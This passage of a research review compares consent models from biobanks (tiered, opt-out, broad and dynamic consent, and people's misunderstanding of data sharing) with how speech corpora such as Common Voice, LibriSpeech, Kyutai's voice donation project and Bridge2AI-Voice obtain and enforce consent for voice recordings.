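| Options on the original form | Public release at first | Public release after explanation | Restricted release after explanation | No release after explanation |
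|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | 100% | 62.1% | 31.9% | 6.0% |
| Public or none | 84.9% | 50.9% | 30.2% | 18.9% |
| Public, restricted or none | 66.4% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 16.8% |

Fewer people chose public release when the form offered more alternatives. But even those who had seen all the options from the start became more cautious after the explanation, so listing the options hadn't been enough. The visit itself may have made people wary by suggesting that there was something to worry about. Everyone had the same debriefing, so the trial can't separate that effect from better understanding. Only one person declined to take part in the genome studies because of data sharing, so giving people the choice did little to reduce enrollment.

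The default setting also affects what people choose to share. Kim and colleagues randomly gave the Californian patients either an opt-in form, on which they ticked what they would share, or an opt-out form, on which they unticked what they wouldn't. (The few who used paper could only get the opt-in form.) Patients with the opt-out form were more willing to share each of the 59 items. It made little difference whether the form listed the items one by one or grouped them into 18 categories. A collector therefore influences people's choices whether the boxes start ticked or unticked, but with an opt-in form, a person who skips a box doesn't give permission by accident.

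People may also object to broad consent because they usually aren't told how their data is used afterward. Kaufman and colleagues showed each person in their survey one of eight descriptions of consent, chosen at random. Four of the descriptions promised a website showing which studies were using a participant's information and what each had learned. Without that promise, 64% would share their samples and data under broad consent, compared with 72% to 75% under study-by-study, menu or dynamic consent. With it, the gap nearly disappeared. This suggests that a collector could overcome some of the resistance to broad consent by keeping people informed, without asking for permission every time.

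That result should be treated with some caution. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* reports that in a larger survey by eMERGE, an American network of biobanks, about two-thirds of 13,000 respondents were willing to take part whatever the type of consent. Answers to hypothetical questions can also be unstable. When Kaufman and colleagues asked people at the start and end of a 20-minute survey whether they would join the study, 30% changed their answer, half in each direction.

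### When people change their minds

In Mackenzie's Mission, 282 people, about 7% of those who had answered, made 1,785 changes to their answers. Among portal users, 60.6% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer, so people probably made many of them while still working through the page. Four in five changes turned an "unsure" into a "yes" or a "no". Reversals were rare, with 168 changes from "yes" to "no" and 81 from "no" to "yes". People who had been unsure about universities mostly settled on "yes", while those who had been unsure about companies chose "no" over twice as often as "yes".

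Some changes came much later, often after the project had contacted people. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes. Another 43 people made 219 changes after an email warned them that the portal would close and their answers would become final. News of two large Australian data breaches in the autumn of 2022 had almost no effect. Nobody seems to have reacted to the breach at a telecoms company, and one person tightened five answers in the week after the breach at a health insurer.

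Changes were rarer still in the CHRIS study, where only 22 of more than 13,000 participants revised their choices between 2011 and 2018. Mascalzoni and colleagues report that half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, although one came after more than five years. Participants most often changed which health findings they wanted to hear about, and only nine changes concerned data sharing.

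Yet participants in a 2014 survey for CHRIS said they valued being able to change their choices. In a Canadian survey, *Public attitudes towards genomic data sharing*, 54.1% of people rated the ability to withdraw their data at any time as very important. People can value being able to withdraw even if they never expect to do so, so a collector shouldn't judge whether a withdrawal option is worth having by how many people use it.

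### Agreeing without understanding

A study of recorded interviews shows how easily people agree to something they have misunderstood. VandeVusse, Mueller and Karcher interviewed 64 American women about how surveys ask about abortion (*Qualitative Data Sharing*, 2022). The consent form explained in plain language that researchers at other organisations might receive a transcript without identifying details if the woman agreed. The women could take part whether or not they agreed to sharing, and 59 agreed.

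At the end, the interviewers asked the women what they had understood data sharing to mean. Eighteen described it correctly and 16 did not. Many of the 16 thought it meant taking part in the research, or publishing the findings in an article or a pamphlet. The other 30 answers were too vague to judge. The often-quoted figure of 16 out of 64 may understate the misunderstanding, since 16 is nearly half of the 34 answers that the researchers could assess. The published counts also imply that all 16 had agreed to sharing, while five other women had refused.

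VandeVusse and colleagues withheld the transcript of anyone who hadn't described data sharing accurately, which left only 16 to release. They hadn't directly asked the women to define it, so some who gave vague answers may have understood it. Still, the researchers were right to be strict, given the subject.

*Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* (Pereira, Gibbs and McGuire, 2014) reports similar confusion in the Baylor team's survey of trial participants. Of those surveyed, 54% either couldn't remember whom they had agreed to share their data with or didn't realise that open release meant anyone on the internet could use it.

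Explaining a consent option can change people's decisions as well as their understanding. The Texas Cancer Research Biobank required all participants to accept sharing through a controlled database. It also offered 194 of them open release, and 122 agreed. Staff then gave 37 of those who had agreed a question-and-answer session about the risks and benefits, after which 14 changed their answer to no. Of the 23 who still agreed, 19 showed that they understood what they were agreeing to. *An open access pilot freely sharing cancer genomic data* (Becnel, Pereira and colleagues, 2016) reports that the biobank eventually released data from seven people. The biobank kept the number small to protect privacy and left out people with rare cancers or rare ethnic backgrounds.

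Participants can understand consent information well. *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes an Italian project that gave 430 cancer patients information from several sources and then tested them. More than 95% of their answers were correct. In a Japanese study in the same review, 77% of patients found the information understandable after a personal discussion, compared with 60% after a brochure and 57% after a DVD. These figures are patients' own ratings, so they don't show whether patients could repeat the information.

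One fairly easy safeguard is to ask people to explain data sharing in their own words, and to leave out the data of those who can't. In *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them*, Gowie, Tsakalaki and colleagues (2026) list this among the safeguards they found in 110 publications. They also note that asking for consent to sharing seems unlikely to put people off taking part. Much of that literature is opinion and researchers' accounts of their own projects, so nobody knows how well most of the safeguards work.

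### Contentment, inattention or page design?

A biobank might take a blank preferences page to mean that the participant was happy with broad consent, and for some people this is surely true. In a Swedish study covered by the same review, 85.9% of 930 participants accepted regional ethics committees making decisions about their blood samples on their behalf.

However, contentment doesn't explain the answers people gave when they couldn't miss the questions. All 132 people who enrolled in Mackenzie's Mission with staff beside them answered, so their results can't reflect only those with strong opinions. About 69% of their answers were yes, close to the 66% among everyone who answered. If the thousands who never opened the page hold similar views, many of them gave broad consent that covers uses they would have refused or hesitated over, with commercial use the most likely example. This extrapolates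 from a small group, and the people who skipped the page may have been more relaxed about sharing.

There is some evidence that the people with the strongest worries may be the most likely to look for the settings. If so, judging everyone by the people who made choices would make the others look more cautious than they are. The 19 people who answered after they or their partners had asked staff about data were much stricter than average, saying yes in only 26% of their answers, though they stayed in the project.

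Page design explains the low response in Mackenzie's Mission better than inattention does, though inattention also contributed, since people can't weigh questions they haven't read. Most people who reached the optional page answered it, and it seems unfair to blame people for skipping it when they had come for a genetic test. The two randomised studies show that design also influences people who do read the form.

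CHRIS provides stronger evidence that participants were content to share. They couldn't skip the sharing questions, and 99.7% agreed to sharing with research partners. They don't appear to have agreed to everything out of habit, since 13.5% chose to have their data and samples anonymised or destroyed if they died or became incapacitated.

The small number of later changes is weaker evidence that people were satisfied with their choices. In the Swedish study, only 31.6% of participants believed that they could withdraw their consent, and people who don't know they can withdraw won't do so even if they are unhappy. A single email about a closing date can also prompt hundreds of changes, so inertia must explain some of the earlier lack of changes.

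### What carries over to voice

The findings about forms should apply to voice recordings, because they concern how people deal with menus, defaults and unfamiliar terms. If a recording app puts its consent choices on an optional settings page, most contributors will probably never see them. The collector would then know little about what those contributors want, and shouldn't treat their silence as approval of any particular use.

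Voice contributors are also likely to misunderstand what they are consenting to. Like many of them, the women in the abortion study were recorded while talking to a researcher, and some misunderstood "data sharing" despite a short, plain explanation. "Training a model" is no easier to grasp. Voice contributors probably also prefer universities to companies, which is a problem for speech technology because so many of its collectors are companies.

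The high rates of agreement may not carry over to speech AI. Pereira and colleagues point out that participants in both Texas projects were mostly quite ill, trusted their doctors and were eager to take part in research. CHRIS had the help of local doctors and the regional health system. In the eMERGE survey, people with less trust in healthcare and researchers were more reluctant to take part. Kuo and colleagues' participants accepted commercial profit as long as patients benefited, but a company building a voice assistant has no comparable benefit to offer.

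One focus group participant feared that even if an organisation deleted the original records, "the data that will be generated from that data may continue to exist". This worry applies to voice recordings at least as strongly as to health records, because a speech model trained on the recordings may remain after they are deleted.

Voice contributors may also change their minds more often than biobank participants, because they could hear a synthetic voice that sounds like their own. CHRIS participants rarely see what researchers have done with their blood samples. In Mackenzie's Mission, people revisited their choices after receiving their own results but hardly reacted to news about other people's data.

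## How do speech corpora obtain consent today?

Collectors of speech recordings usually ask for consent once or not at all, and a licence then governs most later uses of the recordings. This resembles broad consent, but often lacks the committees that biobanks rely on. How far it falls short of broad consent depends on what the collector asked for and who controls the recordings afterwards.

Muller, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *CANDOR*, brought together 61 corpora in 17 languages to study dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by damage to the nervous system. For each corpus, they recorded the licence, the institution in charge and the agreement under which they held it. The corpora have 24 types of licence between them, and the speakers include audiobook readers, politicians and people with Parkinson's disease.

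### Recordings of people nobody asked

Many collectors take speech from broadcasts and websites without contacting the speakers. *ALMIEYAR* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier corpora for Arabic speech recognition came from broadcasters or YouTube.

Even sensitive recordings can end up in speech corpora without the speakers' agreement. Two small corpora in Muller and colleagues' collection contain clips from broadcast documentaries of French and German speakers with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The team has no agreement with the broadcasters or the speakers, and no record of ethics approval. It doesn't share the clips, but it uses them to test speech recognisers and to create artificial training speech.

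The best argument for using the clips is that the collection would otherwise have no French dysarthric speech. But its register lists only three French speakers with dysarthria, so someone could have tried to reach them or their families.

None of the biobank consent models resembles this. The closest medical practice is reusing de-identified records without consent, but a voice recording can still identify the speaker after the name is removed.

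Volunteers for LibriVox, a website founded in 2005, read out-of-copyright books aloud and agree to place the recordings in the public domain, so anyone may reuse them for any purpose. In 2015, researchers cut about 1,000 hours of these readings into short clips with matching text and released them as LibriSpeech, which became a standard corpus for speech recognition. A multilingual version followed.

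The readers had allowed all of this as far as copyright goes, but someone who recorded a novel in 2008 was offering it to listeners and probably wasn't thinking about speech software. Muller and colleagues used both audiobook corpora as "healthy controls" for comparison with dysarthric speech, though nobody had recruited the readers for that role. For one test, they also cloned the voices of 20 speakers in each of six languages, drawing the speakers from the multilingual audiobooks and from Common Voice, a corpus of volunteers' recordings.

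The readers gave something like what biobanks call blanket consent, but theirs was weaker, because a donor who gives blanket consent knows that she is contributing to research.

### Donating a voice to everyone

The volunteers who record for Common Voice know what they are contributing to. The Mozilla Foundation, an American non-profit, runs the project. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and other volunteers check the clips. In 2019, Mozilla's *Sharing our Common Voices* announced almost 1,400 hours of speech in 18 languages from more than 42,000 people. By December 2025, the project had 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025).

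Mozilla Common Voice tells volunteers that people building voice applications can use the dataset to train machine learning models. It says it makes the recordings public because companies own most voice datasets, and their products work poorly or not at all in many languages. This is a serious argument for open release, since a small team working on a neglected language can start from Common Voice without negotiating with anyone, which it couldn't do if a committee had to approve each project.

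Mozilla Common Voice's stated purpose, speech technology for neglected languages, doesn't bind the people who use its recordings. Its *Community Playbook* explains that the datasets are released under CC0, a licence that puts them in the public domain. A company may use them to train a speech recogniser or synthesiser, or for something unrelated to the stated purpose. The project also releases clips that two reviewers have rejected, in a separate part of the dataset.

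Access to Common Voice has become somewhat tighter since October 2025, when the Mozilla Foundation made it available only through Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform that it backs and that now operates as a British social enterprise. Developers need an account and must accept the platform's terms. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) require developers to be at least 18, forbid them from trying to identify contributors, and let them host a dataset elsewhere only if its own licence allows it.

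The hosting rule probably gives Common Voice little protection, because Mozilla Data Collective still describes it as a CC0 dataset, and CC0 lets people copy and republish what they download. The ban on identifying contributors has no such exception, so it offers more protection. But it is a contract with the account holder, and someone who gets the files from a third party may never have accepted it.

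Mozilla can close an account if its holder breaks the terms. Organisations that upload their own datasets can be stricter. Mozilla Data Collective's *Privacy Policy* says some may ask for a downloader's name, affiliation and contact details before giving access.

Common Voice therefore comes close to blanket consent, with a contract added at download. Volunteers learn the general purpose, which is an advantage over the audiobook case. The project also lists community participation in decisions among its principles. That gives volunteers some influence over how Common Voice runs, but it is not the same as reviewing what each developer plans to do with the recordings, as UK Biobank's reviewers do.

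Volunteers may not be told the access rules accurately either. Mozilla Common Voice's explanatory page describes an older arrangement in which people download the data after giving an email address. The actual rules are stricter, so the error is fairly harmless, but a collector that changes who can get the recordings, or how, should tell the people who were recorded.

### One form, then open release

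University projects usually begin with a consent process closer to that of biobanks. Researchers explain the project, answer questions and ask for a signature or its digital equivalent. Three corpora described in 2026 did this in quite different settings.

*AfriVoices-KE* contains about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages. Its makers had approval from a review board and a national research permit. Oberkircher, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *Saar-Voice*, recorded nine acquaintances reading almost six hours of text in the German dialect of Saarbrücken. Almieyar, the corpus that Ghahroodi and colleagues built, has 13.7 hours of speech in 17 Arabic dialects for testing speech recognisers. Their published descriptions differ most on withdrawal:

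| Corpus | Payment to speakers | Release | Right to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AfriVoices-KE* | About $16 per accepted hour of audio | CC BY 4.0, through a request form | Not mentioned |
| Saar-Voice | None | Public download | At any time |
| Almieyar | Paid for their time | Permissive licence planned | Before publication |

Saar-Voice makes the most generous promise, but it may be the hardest to keep. Anyone can download the corpus from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, so if the researchers delete their copy, other people's copies remain. Oberkircher and colleagues also link each recording only to a random speaker code. If nobody kept a list matching codes to names, they would have to listen for the voice of a speaker who withdraws to find that person's recordings. They could do that with nine speakers they know, but the Kenyan team could hardly do it with more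 than 4,600.

Almieyar's deadline gives speakers less, but it more accurately reflects what the collectors can deliver. Its consent process also seems the most careful of the three. Ghahroodi and colleagues wrote the forms in each speaker's own dialect, had them read aloud where literacy was uneven, and explained the licence and the plan to redistribute the recordings.

Under the plan, speakers can agree to be acknowledged by name, while the released audio is labelled only with a dialect and a code. The paper gives about 50 minutes of speech per dialect and about 50 minutes per speaker. If both figures are right, some dialects have only one speaker, and anyone could match the name to the voice. Speakers should know about this risk when they agree to be named.

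The consent forms for these corpora resemble broad consent. Saar-Voice speakers agreed to "anonymized storage, sharing and processing" of the recordings, but this wording doesn't mention speech synthesis, the corpus's main purpose. The speakers may well have known about it, since they were acquaintances of the researchers and eight of the nine said they would welcome more digital tools for the dialect. However, a stranger might not infer that purpose from the form.

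These projects mostly lack review after release. An ethics board can examine the plan for collecting the recordings, but once anyone may download them, later users don't have to apply to the board. The Kenyan team uses a request form, though its stated purpose is to track use. The team also prohibits surveillance, discrimination and exploitation. These limits are sensible, but CC BY 4.0 contains none of them, so a developer who reads only the licence would miss them. Ghahroodi and colleagues likewise discourage people from training models on Almieyar, but under a permissive licence this is only a request.

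A corpus's licence can permit uses that its consent form excludes. Muller and colleagues found that speakers in UGAkan, a corpus of the Ghanaian language Akan, had signed a form limiting use of their recordings to training a speech recogniser, but the corpus carries an open licence that permits almost any use with attribution. Limits like these are easily lost when recordings are passed on. A developer could build a synthesiser from the speakers' voices and comply with the licence, yet still go against what the speakers had agreed to.

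Collectors can reduce this problem by asking for each permission separately at the start. Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* for a voice donation project, for example, treats training synthesis models and publishing the recordings as separate choices.

### Recording for pay

Companies that pay for speech can be more direct about why they want it. In *STEERDUPLEX*, Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues (2026) describe a conversational model that can listen and speak at the same time. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They paid contributors $25 to $40 an hour and told them the recordings would be used for training and evaluation. The recordings could be released for research only with the contributor's consent.

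This arrangement partly resembles the CHRIS form, which had compulsory items and a few optional ones. Contributors must agree to model training to take the job, but they can decline public release. They probably understand the main purpose better than most people described in this section, because they are being paid to make recordings for it.

Tyagi and colleagues also let contributors record other people who had explicitly agreed. They trained contributors to obtain speakers' consent, banned bystanders' voices and rejected recordings made without permission. These are good rules, but they leave part of the consent process to contributors, who earn money from the recordings.

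The project had ethics approval, but its description of consent does not mention withdrawal or any outside body that reviews later uses. A narrow purpose can partly make up for these omissions, because if a company trains one kind of model and keeps the recordings to itself, there are fewer unknown uses for a committee to judge. Problems arise if the company later wants to use the recordings to build something else.

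The same model is an example of how far the use of recordings can drift from their original purpose. Part of its training speech came from Fisher, a corpus of English conversations that its makers presented in 2004 as a resource for speech-to-text. More than twenty years later, those conversations helped train the model to reply in speech. A person who took part in 2004 could have understood everything the researchers told her and still not have foreseen this use.

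Payment also affects how free people are to refuse. More than half of the contributors to *AfriVoices-KE* were students or unemployed, and the project paid above the Kenyan minimum wage. For some of them, the money may have mattered more than the terms. This is a reason to pay people for a recording even if they refuse optional permissions such as public release or voice cloning. It isn't a good argument for paying nothing, since companies can profit from donated voices too.

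Paying people also reduces their privacy. The Kenyan team needed phone and identity numbers to send the money, and many participants were uneasy about providing them. The researchers used these details only for payment and stored the recordings under separate codes.

### Consent in eight seconds

People who use voice assistants and chatbots produce recordings while trying to do something else. The provider's terms of service and an account setting usually determine whether the provider trains on what they say.

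An account setting resembles dynamic consent in that the user can return and change it, but it lacks the updates and committees that accompanied the choices in CHRIS. Most people in Mackenzie's Mission never opened the page with their data choices, and users may overlook an account setting just as easily.

Some voice assistants ask for permission aloud. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) examines a feature of Amazon's Alexa that lets people share personal data with "skills", apps made mostly by other companies. If someone asks a taxi skill for a ride, the skill explains why it needs their name, location and phone number. Alexa then reads out the list, and they can answer "I approve" or "no".

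A user asked by voice to share her data with an Alexa skill has eight seconds to respond. Seymour and colleagues' earlier work identified this time pressure as one of four problems with the feature. Alexa can also convey only a little information by speech before the user loses track, and withdrawing permission takes a different procedure from giving it. Finally, Alexa and the skill sound the same, so the user can't tell whether Amazon or the company that wants her data is asking. Many users also wrongly think Amazon makes all the skills.

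The feature covers details such as a phone number and doesn't ask for permission to train on recordings. Training would be harder to explain in the same amount of time, since even "data sharing" confused some of the women in VandeVusse and colleagues' study, who had no time limit.

Seymour and colleagues asked experts from universities, industry and the public sector to rate possible requirements for spoken consent and discuss their reasons. One of the main themes was asking people to make fewer decisions, which fits Ploug and Holm's worry about consent given out of habit. It also means a provider shouldn't respond to criticism by having its voice assistant ask permission every time it records a sentence.

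Platforms check voice assistant skills before offering them to the public, but Seymour and colleagues cite a study in which Amazon and Google approved skills that broke their policies in over 60% of cases. Assistants also sometimes start recording ordinary conversations by mistake, when nobody in the room has agreed to even an eight-second recording.

### Who can show that the speakers agreed?

Muller and colleagues kept detailed records of their corpora, but they hold consent records for individual participants in only a small subset of them. For the rest, they have evidence about the corpus as a whole, such as a signed agreement, an email exchange or the dataset's public page, and they rely on the original institution to have obtained consent properly.

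Hospitals and universities have good reason not to hand over the consent forms, which carry names and signatures. But each organisation that passes on a corpus then relies on the one before it, and a mismatch like the one in UGAkan can go unnoticed unless someone compares the licence with the consent form. Muller and colleagues also acknowledge that ethics approval for the original study doesn't automatically cover combining the recordings with others or releasing models trained on them.

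Their register also shows that the complaint about missing oversight fits ordinary speech much better than clinical speech. Of the 30 corpora that they use only for healthy voices, 28 have open licences. Of the 31 with dysarthric speakers, 19 forbid redistribution, and those 19 include 86.2% of the dysarthric speakers. Researchers must request these recordings from the institution that holds them, which can refuse.

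This is the closest speech corpora come to the broad consent used by biobanks, although an institution that enforces its own conditions isn't necessarily an independent committee. The speaker percentage also depends heavily on one American collection, the Speech Accessibility Project, which supplies 1,236 of the 2,057 dysarthric speakers.

The institutions often control access to the recordings but not the use of models trained on them. Under the Speech Accessibility Project's agreement, a model trained on the recordings counts as a research result if it contains no more than a trivial portion of them. The agreement encourages researchers to publish such models and allows commercial use, even after the agreement has ended. Many people with dysarthria may be glad of this, because better speech recognisers could help them directly. But the institution can refuse to give a company the recordings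 and still have no say over what that company does with a published model.

Muller and colleagues required anything they made from several corpora to respect the strictest terms of each one. They checked the terms on redistribution, commercial use, storage and retention, but forgot to check whether they could make altered versions.

As a result, they generated Portuguese training speech with voice samples from 347 people in AVFAD, a corpus whose licence forbids sharing altered versions. Their own rule should have stopped them from making this speech. They haven't shared it, so they haven't broken the licence, and they deserve credit for reporting the mistake. They have since added the missing check, but all five checks concern what a licence permits. None would establish whether those 347 people had agreed to let anyone generate new speech in their voices.

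## Have tiered or dynamic consent been tried with voice recordings?

Several voice projects have tried tiered consent, usually with two or three choices instead of the longer menus that some biobanks use. No published speech corpus seems to offer full dynamic consent, where contributors have an account in which they can see new uses of their recordings and change their answers, though some projects have built parts of such a system.

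### Two permissions at Kyutai

Kyutai, a non-profit French AI lab, asks volunteers for short recordings to improve Unmute, its software that lets AI models listen and speak. Under Kyutai's *Unmute Voice Donation Project Privacy Policy*, volunteers can let the lab train speech synthesis models on their recordings and offer those models to the public. They can also let it publish the recordings in an open dataset. They must agree to at least one of these uses to take part. This is fair, since Kyutai would otherwise have no use for the recording and a volunteer loses nothing by leaving.

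Kyutai warns that people who download the open dataset may "replicate your voice and use it to say things that you never said". It forbids unlawful uses but admits that it can do little to enforce the ban.

However, the choice gives limited protection against voice cloning. Kyutai advises anyone worried about harmful copies of their voice to refuse both training and public release. During training, the lab computes an embedding of each voice and may use it to generate synthetic speech for further training. Volunteers who agree only to training keep their recordings out of the public dataset, but they can't opt out of having their voices imitated during training.

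Volunteers also can't choose anything between open release and no release, such as sharing only with approved researchers. In the Baylor genome trial, fewer people chose public release when the form offered a restricted alternative, so some of Kyutai's volunteers might prefer restricted sharing too.

Under Kyutai's *Unmute Voice Donation Project Terms of Use* (2025), anyone who submits a recording grants the lab a perpetual licence both to publish it and to use it in its models, whichever box they ticked. Kyutai presumably follows the boxes, because it relies on consent as its legal basis for each use. But someone who read only the terms could conclude that the lab may publish every recording, much as someone who read only UGAkan's open licence could miss the limits in its consent form. Kyutai could fix this by making each part of the licence depend on the matching box.

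Kyutai also checks that volunteers are donating their own voices. Each volunteer reads random sentences aloud, and the lab compares that voice with the one in the donated recording. This is a useful safeguard, since a ticked box on a website doesn't show whose voice is in the file. But the check is mandatory, and Kyutai keeps the check recordings for 15 years on the legal ground of its own legitimate interest, not the volunteer's consent.

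### What happens to speakers who say no

*AlbEmo* (Loka, Lili and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Albanian corpus in which ten speakers each read six neutral sentences in seven emotional styles. The consent form had separate opt-ins for recording, public release and demographic information. Tiered consent like this gives people a real choice only if the project can include those who refuse some options, and it is hard to tell whether this one could.

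The team told speakers that a voice can identify a person, and that nobody can take back downloaded copies of the recordings. This warning is more realistic than Saar-Voice's promise that speakers can withdraw at any time.

The separate question about demographics makes sense in such a small corpus. The speakers came from the University of Tirana community and their families, and the published files give each person's gender, age band, home region and other languages. Some combinations fit only one speaker, so a colleague might recognise that person from the description alone.

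All ten speakers appear in the public corpus with their demographic details. They may all have agreed willingly, or Loka and colleagues may have invited only people who accepted everything. They chose speakers after an interview and a trial recording, and wanted each one to complete every combination of emotion and sentence, so a person who refused public release would have been of little use to them.

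A speech laboratory in Pittsburgh still included people who hadn't agreed to open release. Heyne, Tardif and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset of speech produced with delayed auditory feedback*, recorded 55 people who heard their own voices through headphones up to a quarter of a second late, which disrupts speech. When they joined, participants agreed to share their data through a password-protected database. The team later decided to offer open release, got ethics board approval and emailed participants to ask for permission.

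The recordings of the 23 people who agreed are now public, under a licence that requires only credit. The other 32 people's recordings are in a restricted database. Researchers have to apply for access, the paper's corresponding author reviews each request, and recipients may not share the files.

The 32 people in the restricted database did not necessarily refuse, because anyone who missed the email or didn't answer it was put there too. Heyne and colleagues don't report how many people replied. If all 55 did, 42% of them agreed, but if only 30 did, 77% agreed. The refusal rate could therefore be anywhere up to 58%.

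The people who agreed don't seem to have been much more committed to the study than the others. Of the 23 who agreed, 17 had come back for a second recording session, as had 25 of the other 32. This is weak evidence, since someone can enjoy a laboratory visit and still ignore a later email about it.

The team handled this well. When it thought of a use that the original consent didn't cover, it asked participants again and treated silence as a no. It also asked returning participants for verbal consent before their second session. Asking again took only an email survey, and it is close to what CHRIS does when it needs something new from participants. The drawback is that more than half of the speakers are missing from the open dataset.

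A German project gives a better idea of how many people refuse publication, because everyone had to choose before recording began. *Everyday Activity Science and Engineering Table Setting Dataset* (Meier, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 people who set a table in a laboratory at the University of Bremen. Participants wore microphones and brain sensors while cameras filmed them, and in half of the planned trials they described aloud what they were doing.

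Participants could agree to publication of their data, including video and audio that would identify them, or take part on condition that the data stayed within the project. The information sheet explained the chance of being identified and the limits on deleting data later. A legal scholar from the university's ethics committee helped develop the process.

Meier and colleagues report that 78 participants consented to publication, so the other 22 presumably chose the private option. However, participants couldn't publish their voices without the video, and some of the 22 may have objected only to the video. People who dislike being recorded were also unlikely to volunteer for a session of more than three hours with so much recording equipment.

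The gap between 78% in Bremen and 42% in Pittsburgh is probably due more to procedure than to attitudes. The Bremen participants had to answer with a researcher present, while those in Pittsburgh had to notice an email and respond to it. Biobank participants were similarly much more likely to answer questions they couldn't miss.

A consent form can also separate two uses without letting people choose between them. The consent procedure for *MindTS-MMD*, a Chinese dataset about children with Tourette syndrome, distinguished the research team's use of the raw recordings from the sharing of more abstract data with outsiders. Every child's guardian agreed to both. The distinction helped explain what would leave the project, but it didn't produce groups of families with different permissions, as the choices in Pittsburgh and Bremen did.

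### Layers of access in Bridge2AI-Voice

Bridge2AI-Voice, the American programme's voice dataset, also has several levels of sharing, but the level depends on the type of data instead of the participant. The 2026 release (Bensoussan, Sigaras and colleagues, *Bridge2AI-Voice*) covers 48,226 recordings of 1,370 people at five sites in the United States and Canada. Most participants are patients with voice, neurological, mood or respiratory disorders. As in earlier versions, the release contains only data derived from the recordings, not the audio.

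| Material | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| Pitch, loudness and similar measures | Researchers with an approved account who sign an agreement |
| Transcripts and spectrograms (pictures of sound) from set tasks | The same researchers |
| Transcripts and spectrograms from free speech | Nobody yet, because they need further review |
| Some sensitive details, such as medication and drug use | Researchers with controlled access |
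| Original audio | Researchers with approval from the access committee and their own institution |

The project doesn't release speaker embeddings, while Kyutai includes them in its open dataset. Bensoussan and colleagues also removed every second time step from the spectrograms to make speakers harder to identify, though that doesn't guarantee anonymity.

The rules for the audio come from PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse* (2026). The PhysioNet website hosts the derived data, and a separate platform, Synapse, distributes the recordings.

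This arrangement is better described as broad consent, though it resembles tiered consent. Staff ask patients to agree to data collection and to sharing for research in general, rather than for particular studies. Clayton and colleagues explain that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires wide access to Bridge2AI datasets, and that research participants usually have to accept a funder's sharing plan. The layers restrict what researchers can access, and participants don't appear to choose among them.

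Bridge2AI's Registered Access Agreement, which covers the derived data, sets many of the limits that a biobank's rules would. Researchers who sign it may use the data for commercial or non-commercial research. They promise not to identify or contact participants, or give the data to collaborators who haven't signed their own agreement. They must also destroy their copies if the data provider asks.

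These promises offer more protection than an open corpus's licence because everyone who receives the data is supposed to have made them, but they are still hard to enforce. Clayton and colleagues warn that repositories often lack the staff and legal powers to check what users do, and doubt that temporarily suspending access is enough to deter misuse.

Biobank participants are consistently warier of companies than of universities, so an obvious choice to offer people who give voice recordings is whether companies can use their data. But the NIH expects the projects it funds not to put industry at a disadvantage. Clayton and colleagues note that the NIH has to approve any restriction to non-profit use, even one already in the consent form. An American voice project may therefore struggle to offer the option its participants want most.

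Such a restriction can at least apply to a whole dataset. According to PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Pediatric Cohort is via Synapse* (2026), the derived data from children are available only for non-commercial research.

Bridge2AI-Voice can also remove people from later versions. Nineteen participants in the previous release are missing from the current one. Bensoussan and colleagues give several possible reasons, including poor recordings and changes in consent, eligibility or sharing status, so we don't know how many people changed their minds. Each participant keeps the same code from one version to the next, which makes it practical to find and remove one person's data.

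### What doctors wanted patients to control

Most of these projects let people decide what others may do with a recording. Doctors who imagined recording their consultations were also concerned about what the recording would contain. In *AI Consent Futures*, Wilcox (2023) summarises a study she did with Robin Brewer and Fernando Diaz. They asked 16 American doctors in primary, urgent and emergency care about an AI assistant that would help write medical notes. The recorded conversations would also be used to train language models.

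The researchers used design fiction, a method in which people reason about a technology by working through an imagined future that includes it. The fiction here was the process of asking patients for consent, and it prompted the doctors to draw on their experience of explaining consent and treating patients.

The doctors thought recordings could help patients remember a consultation and could preserve their own words in the medical record. But almost all the doctors who described benefits attached conditions, such as near-perfect speech recognition or a way to select which parts of the audio the assistant could use.

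Wilcox sorts their worries into eight groups: loss of trust, self-censorship, obstacles to care, legal risks, patients who can't consent, extra work, privacy, and transcription errors. Some of these would arise even if the patient had agreed to every use of the recording. A patient who knows about the microphone might leave out something the doctor needs to hear. Software could enter a joke in her record as fact, and she might lose access to a service as a result. If she mentions violence by a partner, keeping any record of it could put her in danger.

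The doctors expected patients to ask where the recordings would go and how to have particular statements left out, and worried that these questions would take up consultation time. Patients can't settle these questions by signing a form at the start, because they don't yet know what they will say.

One solution is to ask again after the recording, when speakers know what they are releasing. In *NSS-ID (Nusantara speech sample Indonesian dataset)*, Atika, Dwijayanti and Suprapto obtained consent to public release from 20 Indonesian speakers, then had each of them approve the recordings before adding them to the dataset. This is manageable with 20 people in planned sessions but would be much harder in an emergency department. A clinic could more easily let patients pause the recording, or delete part of it within a few days.

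The study with doctors is useful for finding problems but can't show how common they would be. It involved no patients, and the doctors were reacting to a hypothetical consent process.

### What stands in the way of dynamic consent

*Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (2024) calls for "explicit and ongoing informed consent" to the collection, use and sharing of speech. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate data to open-source AI, cites the argument that dynamic consent suits AI especially well because developers may reuse the same data in several rounds of training. Participants in the study could set permitted uses on a dashboard, but the dashboard was not part of a working speech corpus.

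TWB Voice, a speech collection project run by the non-profit CLEAR Global, comes closer in practice. According to CLEAR Global's *7.3 Informed consent*, contributors register on a platform and then accept a separate form about their voice data. They can contact the organisation at any time to have their data deleted or to ask about downloads. This is more than most corpora offer, but contributors have to make contact themselves. A list of downloads would also show them only who had obtained the files, not what had been built with them.

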